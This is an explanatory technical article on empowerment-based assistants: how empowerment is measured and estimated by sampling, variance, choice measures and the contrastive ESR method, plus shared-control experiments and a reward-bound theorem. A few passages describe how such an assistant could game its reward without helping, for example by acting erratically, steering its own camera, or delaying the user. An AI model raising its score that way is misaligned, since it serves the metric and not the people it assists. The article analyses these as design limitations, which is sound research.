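# How empowerment-based assistants behaved in shared-control experiments

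## What an empowerment-based assistant is and how it is tested

An empowerment-based assistant is a robot or computer program whose training rewards it for increasing a person's control over what happens next. Its designers do not tell it what the person wants, and it has no component for inferring this. Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can affect its future. Since 2020, a few research groups have trained and tested such assistants, mostly in small simulated worlds. These include grids in which a user has to get past obstacles, the cooking game Overcooked, and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. In most of the tests, a program takes the place of the person.

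### The assistance problem

An assistant may not know what the person it is helping wants to do. *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors, A to D, for a person who wants to go through C. With goal inference, the robot watches how the person moves, estimates which door they are heading for and opens that one. If it wrongly picks B, the person stays stuck. An empowerment-based robot instead opens whichever doors increase what the person can do. Door A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C, so the robot opens only B and C. The person can then walk through C, even though the robot had no information about their goal.

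Goal inference is the main alternative to empowerment and the more common approach. In its simplest form, the assistant keeps a list of possible goals with a probability for each. Every time the user acts, the assistant multiplies each goal's probability by the chance that someone with that goal would have acted that way, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It then acts to further the goals that now look likely. More ambitious versions, called inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games, estimate a whole reward function, which gives a score to every outcome the user might care about. All versions need a model of how people behave when they want something, and the simple form also needs the true goal to be on the list. Du and colleagues argued for empowerment by citing these two weaknesses, though they concede that goal inference does better when the list is short and correct.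 Research on goal inference continues. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 12 people steered a robot with help from a goal-inferring assistant, and 11 of them preferred it to the alternatives, which included steering alone.

Because an empowerment-based assistant tries to widen a person's options in general, it can work against someone who wants to narrow them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer choices about where to go on holiday.

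### Control in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* in 2005, borrowing it from communication theory. It treats an agent's actions as a message sent through a channel. The world is the channel, and what the agent senses some steps later is the message received. The more of the message gets through, the more control the agent has.

The underlying quantity is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a sequence of actions A and the state S that the agent senses afterwards, it is

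I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [ p(s|a) / p(s) ]

where p(a) is the probability that the agent picks the sequence a, p(s|a) is the probability of ending in state s after that sequence, p(s) is the probability of s overall, and the sum runs over all pairs of a and s. If the actions make no difference, the ratio in the brackets is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the whole sum is 0.

This value depends on p(a), that is, on the agent's habits. Empowerment removes the dependence by taking the best case, which information theorists call the capacity of the channel:

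E = max I(A; S), over all possible choices of p(a)

The number of steps in the sequence is the horizon.

In a simple example, a user on a grid can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. The horizon is one step, nothing is random, and a move into a block leaves the user in place. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv showed in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also from 2005, that empowerment in a world like this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different cells the user can reach.

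| Blocked sides | Cells the user can end in | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 3 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| 1 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 0 | 5 | 2.32 bits |

A user walled in on all four sides stays in the same cell whichever key they press, so there is one possible outcome and 0 bits. If an assistant drags one block away, there are two outcomes and 1 bit. Open floor gives five outcomes and 2.32 bits. Removing the first block adds 1 bit and removing the last adds about a third of a bit, so this kind of score rewards the assistant most for freeing a user who is completely stuck.

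The case with three blocked sides also shows what the maximum in the definition does. A user who presses the five keys equally often will leave the cell one time in five, which gives a mutual information of 0.72 bits. To get the full bit, the user has to head for the opening half the time. A user who always heads for it scores 0, because an outcome that was certain in advance carries no information. The difference matters in practice because some later assistants score the user's actual habits, a quantity called effective empowerment, instead of the best case.

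Counting outcomes measures empowerment only when nothing is random. Suppose the open floor were ice that moved the user in a random direction whatever key they pressed. All five cells would still be possible, but empowerment would be 0 because the user's choice would not affect the result.

Empowerment also depends on what counts as a different outcome. Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment over five steps for an agent on a grid that was empty except for one box, which the agent could push. When the agent sensed only its own position, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. When it also sensed the box's position, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because finishing in the same cell with the box in different places now counted as different outcomes. A designer who decides what goes into the state therefore also decides which kinds of control the assistant's training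 will reward.

The other major choice is the horizon. On open floor an agent can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five. A longer horizon takes in more distant obstacles, but the computation grows fast. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten. This is one reason most work on empowerment has, as Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, stayed with "tabular" settings, worlds so small that a program can list every state. For larger worlds, researchers use substitutes. Du and colleagues measure how widely random futures scatter (the variance proxy), others count the states open to the user, ignoring actions ("choice" measures), and others train neural networks to estimate the information directly.

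Empowerment describes what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, mention an agent that would move to where it could jump off a cliff but would not jump, because it would have fewer options at the bottom.

### The common design of the experiments

In most of these experiments, the user is simulated by a program with its own rule for reaching a goal. In Du and colleagues' grid, the program moves greedily towards the target. In the Overcooked tests of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, it is trained to copy recorded behaviour. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) keep the user's rule fixed so that any change in the results comes from the assistant, though they acknowledge that real people might adapt to what the assistant does.

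The assistant learns by reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward in total. The resulting rule for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy. Later rewards usually count for less. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the training multiplies each reward by γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

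In Du and colleagues' version the reward is

R = R_original + c × E_user

The first term covers anything unrelated to the user's goal, such as a robot's need to avoid collisions. The second is the user's estimated empowerment, weighted by c. Yang and colleagues use both a horizon and a discount factor. The horizon sets how far ahead each empowerment score is calculated, and the discount factor determines how training adds up the scores collected along the way. The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* has no fixed horizon. It picks a future state a random number of steps ahead, with distant steps less likely. The discount factor γ sets these probabilities, so γ = 0.9 means looking about ten steps ahead on average.

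The experimenters then judge the assistant by whether the user reached the goal, how quickly, or how many points the user earned, none of which the empowerment score includes. They compare the result with those from goal inference, an assistant that acts at random or does nothing, or an "oracle" that knows the goal from the start. In the lander experiments, Du and colleagues also reward the assistant for landing successfully at the right site, although it cannot observe where that site is. Those experiments therefore test empowerment as an addition to an ordinary task reward.

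Judging by goals matters because the approach assumes that a user with more control will get more of what they want. *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), a paper on computer-game characters, says the method should work in games where progress towards a goal comes with more options and influence, which it takes to be most games. This assumption does not hold in every environment. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant maximising empowerment can favour an interface with broad influence over things that matter to no goal, instead of one that would let the user attain every goal they might hold. They also compared empowerment with two goal-based measures in randomly generated environments. The scores were correlated, but they agreed on the best state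 only about half the time. An increase in measured empowerment is therefore weak evidence that the assistant helped anyone.

### Beside the user, or on the same controls

The experiments use two types of setting. In a shared workspace, the user and the assistant are separate agents in the same place, like two cooks in a kitchen. The assistant affects the user only by acting on their surroundings, such as by moving a block or passing an onion. It can get in the user's way, but it can't intercept or change the user's commands.

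In shared autonomy, a user and an assistant jointly control one machine. The assistant, here called a copilot, receives the user's command and either passes it on or substitutes another. In the lander task, the user and the copilot have the same six actions, which are combinations of a main thruster and two side thrusters. Du and colleagues started from a method in which the copilot can override a command only if it estimates that the command is worse than the best available action by more than a set margin.

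Empowerment means something slightly different in the two settings. In a workspace, the designer can compute it for the user's actions alone. On a shared machine, as Du and colleagues point out, the user's empowerment and the copilot's are coupled because both act through the same lander. A high score indicates that the lander is easy to control, but not necessarily that the user controls it. Salge and Polani had already described the underlying difficulty in 2017. Control over a single shared variable is limited, and if one party has all of it, the other has none.

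### From game companions to a user study

Early work on empowerment mainly used it to motivate an agent acting on its own behalf. Klyubin and colleagues summed it up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, 2016) used it to help someone else, the player of a dungeon game. The NPC (non-player character, a game character controlled by the computer) was meant to be a useful companion without a script. At each turn it chose the action with the highest weighted sum of three quantities: the player's empowerment (weight 0.5), the companion's own empowerment (0.2), and the companion's influence on what the player senses (0.3), which kept it close enough to help.

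In staged scenes, the companion shot enemies that threatened the player and stayed out of the player's path. It followed the player down a narrow corridor that it would have avoided if it had considered only its own empowerment. It also tended to flee from the player, because its model treated all the player's possible actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this with a "trust" rule that excludes such attacks from the calculation. They chose the weights by experiment, described the scenes qualitatively, and left the question of whether people would enjoy such a companion to later work.

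Salge and Polani applied the idea to robots. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics tell a robot to prevent harm to humans, obey them and protect itself, but a word like "harm" is hard to turn into a program. They proposed that maximising the human's empowerment could do part of the same job without language. In one of their simulations, a laser barrier blocks a person's way, and the robot can stand in the beam unharmed. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot does this, but only if the person is close enough to get past the barrier. Their empowerment falls if the robot stands right beside them, because the robot is then in the way.

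Salge and Polani acknowledged that the robot needs a model of what the person can do and perceive. A robot that looks only a short time ahead might stop a bullet, but it could not account for a restriction whose benefits come years later, such as an environmental law. There was also little evidence that people care about empowerment. Salge and Polani cite a 2013 study by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. The participants in that study controlled the task manually, without an assistant trying to raise their empowerment.

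In 2020, Du and colleagues reported what they believed to be the first successful use of empowerment-based assistance with real users. Twenty people played Lunar Lander with two copilots, one trained with an empowerment term in its reward and one without. Because the copilots kept learning while each person played, the empowerment score had to be computed quickly during the game, and calculating exact empowerment was far too slow.

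## Estimating empowerment by sampling possible futures

Exact empowerment is slow to calculate for two reasons. It requires the probability of every outcome after every sequence of actions, and a long horizon means millions of sequences. It also requires finding the mix of sequences that gives the highest mutual information. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts with every sequence equally likely. It then makes sequences more likely if their outcomes differ more from the average outcome, and repeats this step until the result stops changing. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013), a survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani, describes a version for continuous quantities, such as position and speed, that uses random samples in place of exact sums. This version still needs a model of what each action does, and it has to run the whole loop again for every state.

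During training, an assistant needs an empowerment score for each state it visits. Du and colleagues trained their lander copilots for 500 games of up to 1,000 steps, so each copilot could need half a million scores. They and several later groups therefore estimate empowerment from a sample of simulated futures, or replace it with something simpler.

### Counting end states

AvE's reward includes the user's estimated empowerment, E_user, multiplied by a weight that Du and colleagues call c_emp. They calculated E_user in one way for their grid and in another for the lander. On the grid, the program takes these steps:

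1. Start from the current positions of the user and the blocks.
2. Simulate 1,000 random futures from there, each as long as the horizon.
3. Record where the user and the blocks are at the end of each one.
4. Count the distinct end states and take the logarithm.

The program assumes only that the user can move into any free neighbouring cell. It needs no information about the user's policy or goal.

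The method comes from *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014), which used it for an agent that dug and built in a world of blocks. The agent had 12 possible actions and looked 15 steps ahead, which gives about 15 quadrillion sequences. The program tried 1,000 of them at random. That could be enough because the program counted only the agent's final location and the paper's first world had 72 cells, so there were at most 72 outcomes to find.

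In a deterministic world, sampling can miss possible outcomes but never adds impossible ones, so the estimate is never too high. The chance that m samples include an outcome of probability p is 1 − (1 − p)^m. Salge and colleagues tested the method on cases with ten possible outcomes, where the true value is 3.32 bits. If all ten are equally likely, 50 samples include nearly all of them. If one has a probability of 91% and the others 1% each, the formula implies that 50 samples include only about 4.6 outcomes on average, and the estimate drops to roughly 2.2 bits.

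The estimate therefore favours places that the user can reach by many routes. Salge and colleagues saw some merit in this, since a user with several routes to a place can still get there when one of them closes. But it is a drawback when the user has only one way out, because the samples may miss it. Suppose the user has five actions to choose from, and only one sequence of five moves leads to a certain cell. A random sequence has a 1 in 3,125 chance of getting there, so 1,000 samples will miss the cell almost three times out of four. When they do, blocking the route would not change the assistant's score.

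Salge and colleagues restricted the method to worlds without randomness. On the icy floor described earlier, where the user slides in a random direction, the method would count all five cells and give the user a score of 2.32 bits, even though the user has no control. The assistant's own moves can cause a similar error. Du and colleagues' count includes the positions of the blocks, which the user is too weak to move. If the simulated futures include moves by the assistant, the blocks will end up in various places, which will raise the user's score even though the user didn't move them.

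### The variance proxy

Counting breaks down when positions are continuous. Hardly any two simulated flights of a lander end at exactly the same point, so ten flights would produce ten distinct end states and a score of 3.32 bits almost wherever the lander started. Du and colleagues measured how widely the end points scatter instead. Their procedure, the variance proxy, runs as follows:

1. Start a simulation in the current state.
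2. Pick a random action, update the state, and repeat for T steps. One such run is a rollout.
3. Store the final state.
4. Repeat until there are N final states, then return their variance, the average squared distance from their mean.

For the lander, N was 10 and the program used only the final positions. This calculation is fast enough to run while someone plays, but variance and empowerment measure different things.

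Suppose a user stands in the middle of a corridor, at position 0. In one arrangement, a moving walkway carries them to −5 or +5, whichever they choose. In another, they can walk to any of the seven cells from −3 to +3. If the end points in each arrangement are equally likely, the scores are:

| Possible end points | Count | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| −5 or +5 | 1 bit | 25 |
| −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 2.81 bits | 4 |

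An assistant that counts end states would choose the open floor, but one that uses variance would choose the walkway because its two end points are so far apart, even though nothing lies between them.

The two measures also value the removal of obstacles differently. In the earlier example of a user with blocks on all four sides, the count gives the most credit for removing the first block. If the user presses the five keys at random, the summed variance of the horizontal and vertical positions rises from 0 to 0.16 when the first block is removed, and from 0.56 to 0.80 when the last is removed. The variance therefore gives more credit for removing the last obstacle around a user who can already move than for freeing one who is completely stuck. In the grid tests, the variance still worked nearly as often as the count, but users took longer to reach their goals.

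Variance also depends on units. Measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres multiplies it by 10,000, whereas a count of cells stays the same. The weight c_emp has to compensate, so a value that suits one task may not suit another. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated lander pilots and got the best results with 0.001. Their algorithm also "flattens" the final states into a single list of numbers before taking the variance, which, taken literally, mixes horizontal and vertical coordinates. Ten rollouts that all ended at (0, 10) would then score 25, despite having no scatter.

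### Control and noise

Du and colleagues state two assumptions behind the proxy: "homogeneous noise", meaning that random disturbances are equally strong in every state, and a high signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that actions affect the outcome much more than the disturbances do. The proxy needs these assumptions because only part of the variance of the end states reflects control. It returns the total variance, P + N, where P is the spread that comes from taking different actions, which does reflect control, and N is the spread that would remain if the actions were the same every time.

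When both parts follow a bell curve, a standard result in information theory gives the mutual information in bits as

I = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

If N is the same everywhere, a state with a higher variance also has a higher I, and the proxy ranks states correctly. If N differs between states, the ranking can reverse. For example, a state with P = 4 and N = 1 has a variance of 5 and an I of 1.16 bits, while a state with P = 1 and N = 9 has a variance of 10 but an I of only 0.08 bits.

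A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper gave the example of a wheelchair designed to empower its occupant, who could use a pedestrian crossing or jaywalk. Jaywalking would get the higher score because it has many possible outcomes, while the crossing almost always leads to the other side of the road. Du and colleagues acknowledged that the proxy is sensitive to noise that varies between states. This seems a serious limitation for any use outside a game, since dangerous situations are often where outcomes vary most for reasons the user can't control.

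Before the user study, the main evidence for the proxy came from a pendulum. Du and colleagues mapped the proxy over the pendulum's possible states and compared the result with a map of its known empowerment over a long horizon. Both maps peaked where the pendulum stands upright, since small pushes can send it either way from there, and both had comparatively low values where it lacks the energy to swing over the top. The comparison was only visual and covered one simple system, and Du and colleagues left a rigorous study of the proxy to later work. They also noted that larger sets of actions need more computation, and suggested uses with few actions, such as steering a mobility device or steadying a utensil.

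Ten rollouts also give only a rough estimate. If the points are normally distributed, a variance calculated from ten of them is typically off by almost half the true value. Training reduces the effect of this error somewhat, because the assistant learns from many scores and their errors partly cancel out.

To separate control from noise, an estimator has to track which action led to which end state. Yang and colleagues do this in their grid experiments, with a horizon of three steps. For each first action the user could take, their program simulates many futures and tallies the end states. It then calculates the mutual information between the first action and the end state. On the icy floor, the tallies would look alike for every action, and the estimate would approach zero as the number of rollouts grew. With few rollouts, the tallies would differ by chance, and the user would seem to have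 some control. The program also needs an assumption about everyone else on the grid, so it has the bystander move at random when it calculates the user's empowerment.

### Choice instead of control

A simpler approach is to ignore the user's actions and look only at where the user might end up. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) proposed three such measures, which they call choice.

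Discrete choice is the number of different states the user may be in after n steps. It is easy to interpret, but it gives a state the user almost never reaches the same weight as one they reach often. It also has the same trouble with continuous positions as AvE's count.

Entropic choice takes the probabilities into account. It is the entropy of the user's state S after n steps, a measure in bits of how unpredictable that state is:

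H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

With five equally likely cells, entropic choice is 2.32 bits, the logarithm of the discrete choice. If the user goes to one cell 80% of the time and to each of the others 5%, entropic choice falls to 1.12 bits. It cannot exceed the logarithm of the discrete choice.

Immediate choice shortens the horizon to one step and assumes that every action leads to a different state. The entropy of the user's next state then equals the entropy of their next action, so the program needs only the user's policy to calculate it. This method therefore requires the least computation of the three, but its assumption fails when something blocks the user's way. A user walled in on four sides who presses the five keys equally often has an immediate choice of 2.32 bits, although every key leaves them in the same cell.

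The link to empowerment comes from another way of writing mutual information:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

H(S|A) is the uncertainty about the final state that remains once the user's actions are known. Entropic choice drops this term and uses only H(S). If the world has no randomness and the assistant's actions are also known, H(S|A) is zero and entropic choice equals effective empowerment, the value for the user's actual habits. If those habits also spread the user evenly over every state they could reach, entropic choice equals full empowerment. On the icy floor, H(S) and H(S|A) are equal, so empowerment is zero, but entropic choice is still 2.32 bits.

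Conditioning on the assistant's actions matters in training because an assistant rewarded only for the entropy of the user's position could raise its score by acting erratically. If the user stands still in a lift and the assistant sends it up or down on a coin toss, the user's final position has 1 bit of entropy. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore measure how uncertain the user's position is when the assistant's actions over the same n steps are known, which in the lift example gives 0 bits. This correction doesn't cover unpredictability from other sources, such as a bystander or the weather.

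Entropic and immediate choice depend on the user's habits, so they can undervalue helping someone who knows what they want. A user who always takes the same path to the same goal scores zero on both measures, however many doors are open. Discrete choice has the same problem if the program counts only the states that the user's current policy leads to.

### What each estimator needs

| Estimator | What the designer must supply | Effect of randomness in the world |
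|---|---|---|
| Count of end states | Simulator, user's possible actions | Can mistake noise for control |
| Variance proxy | Simulator, possible actions, states expressed as numbers | Adds noise to the score |
| Mutual information from rollouts | Simulator, possible actions, assumptions about how others behave | Separates noise from control, given enough rollouts |
| Discrete and entropic choice | Observed movements of the user, assistant's actions | Can mistake noise for choice |
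| Immediate choice | User's policy, or an estimate of it | Ignores it |

The simulator is the most demanding requirement, because the program has to copy the current situation, play it forward many times and return to where it was. This is easy in a game, which can serve as its own simulator, but much harder in a real kitchen.

In small grids, Franzmeyer and colleagues estimate choice from observation alone. Their program counts how often the user moves from each state to every other, converts the counts into probabilities, and applies these n times to estimate which states the user can reach in n steps. This assumes, for simplicity, that the assistant stays where it is. The method requires observing only the user's states, not their actions, but it treats any place the user has never gone as unreachable. The table of probabilities also becomes unmanageable as the number of states grows.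 In their larger tests, Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice, computed from the user's policy.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* argues that rollouts don't scale to complex environments. Its method, ESR, instead trains neural networks on recorded interactions, so it doesn't need a simulator, but the assistant must be able to observe the user's actions.

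## Estimating empowerment by contrastive learning

Myers, Ellis and colleagues developed Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR) in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* for settings such as Overcooked played from images. A successor representation describes a situation by what tends to come after it. Because ESR relies on records of what the user did, not the most they could have done, it estimates effective empowerment rather than the maximum possible.

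### What ESR measures

At each step, ESR measures how much the user's current action reveals about a state some random number of steps later. With discount factor γ, the delay is k steps with probability (1 − γ)γ^(k−1). If γ is 0.9, the delay is a single step 10% of the time and more than 20 steps 12% of the time. The score is the mutual information between the action and that later state:

I(a; s⁺ | s) = average of log₂ [ P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s) ]

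where s is the current state, a is the user's action and s⁺ is the later state. Both probabilities assume that the user and the assistant carry on afterwards as they usually do.

Suppose a user at a fork turns left or right equally often, and each turn always leads to its own room. The room the user reaches had a probability of 1 given the action and 0.5 without it, so the action carries log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit of information about the room. Now suppose the floor is slippery and each turn leads to the intended room only 75% of the time. The logarithm is then 0.58 when the user reaches the intended room (0.75/0.5) and −1 when they slip into the other one (0.25/0.5), for an average of 0.19 bits, about a fifth of the score without slipping.

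Yang and colleagues define effective empowerment over a whole sequence of actions, with a fixed horizon. ESR scores one action at a time and adds up the scores:

effective empowerment = average of Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

The discount factor therefore sets both how far ahead each score covers and how much later scores count toward the total. If each of the user's actions carries 1 bit, the discounted total at γ = 0.9 is 10 bits. Because the total includes later scores, an assistant can raise it by spending several steps clearing a path, even if the user gains nothing until the path is open.

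### Predictable users

Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable. The score for a step is therefore at most the entropy of the user's own action, given the current state. At a fork where both turns are reliable, the score equals this limit:

| How often the user turns left | Effective empowerment | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 75% | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
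| 90% | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 1 bit |
| 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

As with entropic choice, a perfectly predictable user scores zero. If a user always turns left, blocking the right-hand room would not lower the score and unblocking the left-hand room would not raise it, so the reward gives the assistant no reason to help this user.

Users in experiments are rarely so predictable, partly because their goals vary and the assistant can't see those goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the information flowing from a user's actions to the outcome equals what the outcome reveals about the user's goal plus any randomness in the actions that the goal doesn't explain. A user who is equally likely to want any of four rooms and walks straight to the one they want generates 2 bits, all about the goal. If the assistant could see the goal as part of the state, the same user would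 be predictable and score zero. A user who wavers or makes mistakes can score higher than one who doesn't.

This is awkward for assistance because a choice can score lower even when control over it matters more. A fork between two equally good routes scores 1 bit if the user takes each equally often. A fork between a safe route and a dangerous one scores only 0.08 bits if the user takes the safe one 99% of the time.

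For a user's actual habits, the score is the average distance between the user's average future and the future each action brings about, weighted by how often the user takes that action. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) At a reliable fork where the user turns left 90% of the time, the distances are 0.15 bits for left and 3.32 bits for right, so the score is 0.47 bits. Myers and colleagues also give a geometric account, in which the score is the greatest distance that any of the user's actions can produce. This account is correct when the choice of actions maximises the information, because every action in use then lies at the same, greatest distance from the average, as Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment*.

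### Learning which futures follow

Computing the score directly requires the probability of every later state, which is infeasible when states are images. ESR instead estimates the ratio it needs through contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. Each real pair contains a moment in an episode and a later state from the same episode. To make the mismatched pairs, ESR combines that moment with later states from other records.

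ESR trains three networks, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers, called a representation:

- φ(s, a_R, a_H) represents the current state together with the assistant's action a_R and the user's action a_H.
- φ′(s, a_R) represents the current state and the assistant's action, without the user's.
- ψ(s⁺) represents a later state.

In the experiments each list had 100 numbers. To score how well a moment x matches a later state y, the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, written x·y. For a batch of N real pairs, training maximises

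Σᵢ [ log( e^(xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xᵢ·yⱼ) ) + log( e^(xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ·yᵢ) ) ]

This is the symmetrised InfoNCE objective. The left-hand fraction is the probability that the networks assign to the real later state out of all N in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability that they assign to the moment that actually preceded a given later state. Including it is useful because the left-hand fraction would not change if every match score for a particular moment rose by the same amount, and such shifts would distort the reward.

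ESR uses this objective twice, once to match φ with ψ and once to match φ′ with ψ. After enough training, the matches approach

φ·ψ = log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺) ] − log C₁

φ′·ψ = log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_R) / P(s⁺) ] − log C₂

where P(s⁺) is how common the later state is across all the records and C₁ and C₂ are unknown constants. The networks learn ratios because a state that is common everywhere turns up just as often in mismatched pairs, so its being common doesn't help to identify the real pair.

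Subtracting one match from the other cancels P(s⁺) and gives the assistant's reward:

r = (φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R))·ψ(s⁺)

In the slippery-floor example, suppose each room makes up 10% of the later states in the records. After a left turn, the probability of the left-hand room is 75%, or 7.5 times its usual share. Without knowledge of the turn, it is 50%, or 5 times that share. If the user reaches the left-hand room, the reward is therefore log₂ 7.5 − log₂ 5 = 0.58 bits, the same as in the direct calculation. If the user slips into the other room, the reward is −1 bit. Each reward is a noisy sample, and only the average measures information.

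The unknown constants shift every reward by the same amount. Myers and colleagues point out that this does not change which policy is best, which is true if all episodes last equally long. If an episode ended when the user reached their goal, a positive shift would favour policies that delay the user, and a negative shift would favour policies that end the episode sooner.

Another version of the reward averages over later states in advance, which removes the sampling noise. It assumes that the representations of later states follow a bell curve, and it worked less well in practice.

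### The training loop

Training starts with random networks and an assistant that acts at random. It then repeats four steps:

1. The user and the assistant act together for an episode.
2. The program stores the states and both parties' actions in a memory called a replay buffer.
3. It updates the three representation networks on samples from the buffer.
4. It updates the assistant's policy by reinforcement learning, with r as the reward.

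The networks and the assistant have to improve together, because when the assistant changes its behaviour, the user's actions lead to different futures. The networks must then learn new ratios, which change the reward. One training run took five to ten hours on a single graphics processor.

Myers and colleagues tested two features of this design by removing them (ablation). Both tests used Du and colleagues' grid with 2, 5, 7 or 10 blocks, which the assistant could move one step at a time.

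In one test, Myers and colleagues left the assistant's action out of φ and φ′. The user then earned less reward, and the loss was greatest in the grids with more blocks. They suggest that knowing the assistant's action makes the real later state easier to pick out and the estimate less noisy. But their definition of effective empowerment doesn't include the assistant's action, and adding it changes what counts as control. Suppose that whenever the user presses a key, the assistant randomly sets a switch that decides whether "left" means left or right. The user can't steer, so a score that ignores the assistant's action is 0. But given the position of the switch, the key determines the room, so a score that takes the assistant's action into account is one bit.

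In the other test, they made the assistant greedy by setting the discount factor γ to 0, so that it took whichever action had the best immediate score. It did far worse than the standard assistant (γ = 0.9) at every number of blocks, as one would expect in a grid where freeing someone can take several moves. The comparison shows that planning ahead matters, but not whether ESR's estimate is better than others, since an assistant trained on any empowerment score could plan ahead.

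### What "without inferring rewards" leaves in place

ESR does not use a list of possible goals, a reward function for the user, or a formula for how a person with a given goal behaves. It therefore avoids the failures that occur in goal inference when any of these is wrong.

ESR's assistant learns a great deal about the user. Its networks predict which states follow the user's actions, given how this user tends to behave, and Myers and colleagues describe the representations as encoding which states the user may want to reach. They see this as an advantage over AvE, which rewards the assistant for every state the user could reach, including those the user has no interest in. ESR's assistant therefore adapts to the user's preferences to the extent that the user's habits reflect them. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), a follow-up with language models, calls the objective a proxy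 for the user's reward function.

Myers and colleagues list the need to observe the user's actions as one of the main limitations. This is easy when the user presses keys in a game, but in a kitchen someone would first have to decide what counts as an action and then detect it on camera. They also assume that the user and the assistant see the same state. An assistant that could control its own observations might raise its reward without helping anyone, for example by pointing its camera at whatever the user's movements visibly affect.

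Training with a real person would also take a long time. The training curves in the ablations run to about 250,000 steps with two blocks and 1.5 million with ten. At one action per second, a person would need about three days nonstop for the easiest grid and 17 days for the hardest. The assistant learns by trial and error, so the user would also have to put up with its early mistakes. Every user in the ESR experiments was a program. An assistant for real people would probably have to train with simulated users first, and would then learn from them what follows from an action.

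### A theorem about the user's reward

Myers and colleagues also prove what they believe to be the first formal link between empowerment and the user's reward:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × J

Here J is the user's average reward over all the goals they might have, on a scale where the most it can be is 1. The number e is about 2.718, β measures how consistently the user pursues their goals, and empowerment is in natural units, each worth 1.44 bits. Rearranged, the theorem gives J a floor of (e/β) times the square root of effective empowerment. It depends on four conditions:

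- **A uniform prior over rewards.** Every way of dividing a fixed amount of reward among the states is equally likely to be what the user wants.
- **Ergodicity.** There is some pair of policies for the user and the assistant under which every state has a chance of occurring, wherever they start.
- **A Boltzmann-rational user.** The user picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the reward they can expect after taking it. At β = 0 they act at random, and at high β they nearly always take the best action.
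- **A discount factor close to 1.** The theorem holds for "sufficiently large" γ, with no figure given.

Much of the proof depends on the last condition. As γ approaches 1, the later state moves so far into the future that the direct effects of the current action fade. The action can then reveal only what the user wants, and so where they will tend to spend their time. The rest of the proof shows that a Boltzmann-rational user's actions can reveal much about their goal only if those actions make a difference to their reward.

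At γ = 0.9, the setting in the ablations, the later state is only ten steps away on average, and a user can cross a five-by-five grid from corner to corner in eight steps. Much of the score therefore comes from the direct effects that vanish in the proof. The theorem gives no lower bound for this case and doesn't show how close 0.9 is to being large enough.

The experiments also depart from the other conditions. The user in the grid wants to reach one cell, but a uniform prior covers every arrangement of the user, the assistant and the blocks, so it includes users who care mainly about where the blocks are. Myers and colleagues note that other priors would require a correction favouring the states that users are more likely to want. Calculating it would require some knowledge of people's goals. In Overcooked, the simulated user imitates recorded play and may not be Boltzmann-rational.

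Even where the theorem applies, its lower bound on reward can be small. With one nat of effective empowerment, the bound is 0.27 for a user with β = 10 and 0.027 for a user with β = 100, so for the same effective empowerment, the guarantee is weaker for people who pursue their goals more consistently. The bound also doesn't rank assistants, because one can produce more empowerment than another but less reward while both stay above their bounds. The theorem is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't explain the results.

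*The Geometry of Empowerment*, which Myers co-wrote, gives a newer bound that does not require γ to be near 1. An agent has a set of learned behaviours, finds out what the reward is, and picks the behaviour that best suits that reward. Its average reward is at least about half the information that the choice of behaviour carries about the future, measured in nats. The result assumes that there are finitely many states and that the rewards treat them all evenly, and it applies to an agent acting for itself, without an assistant.

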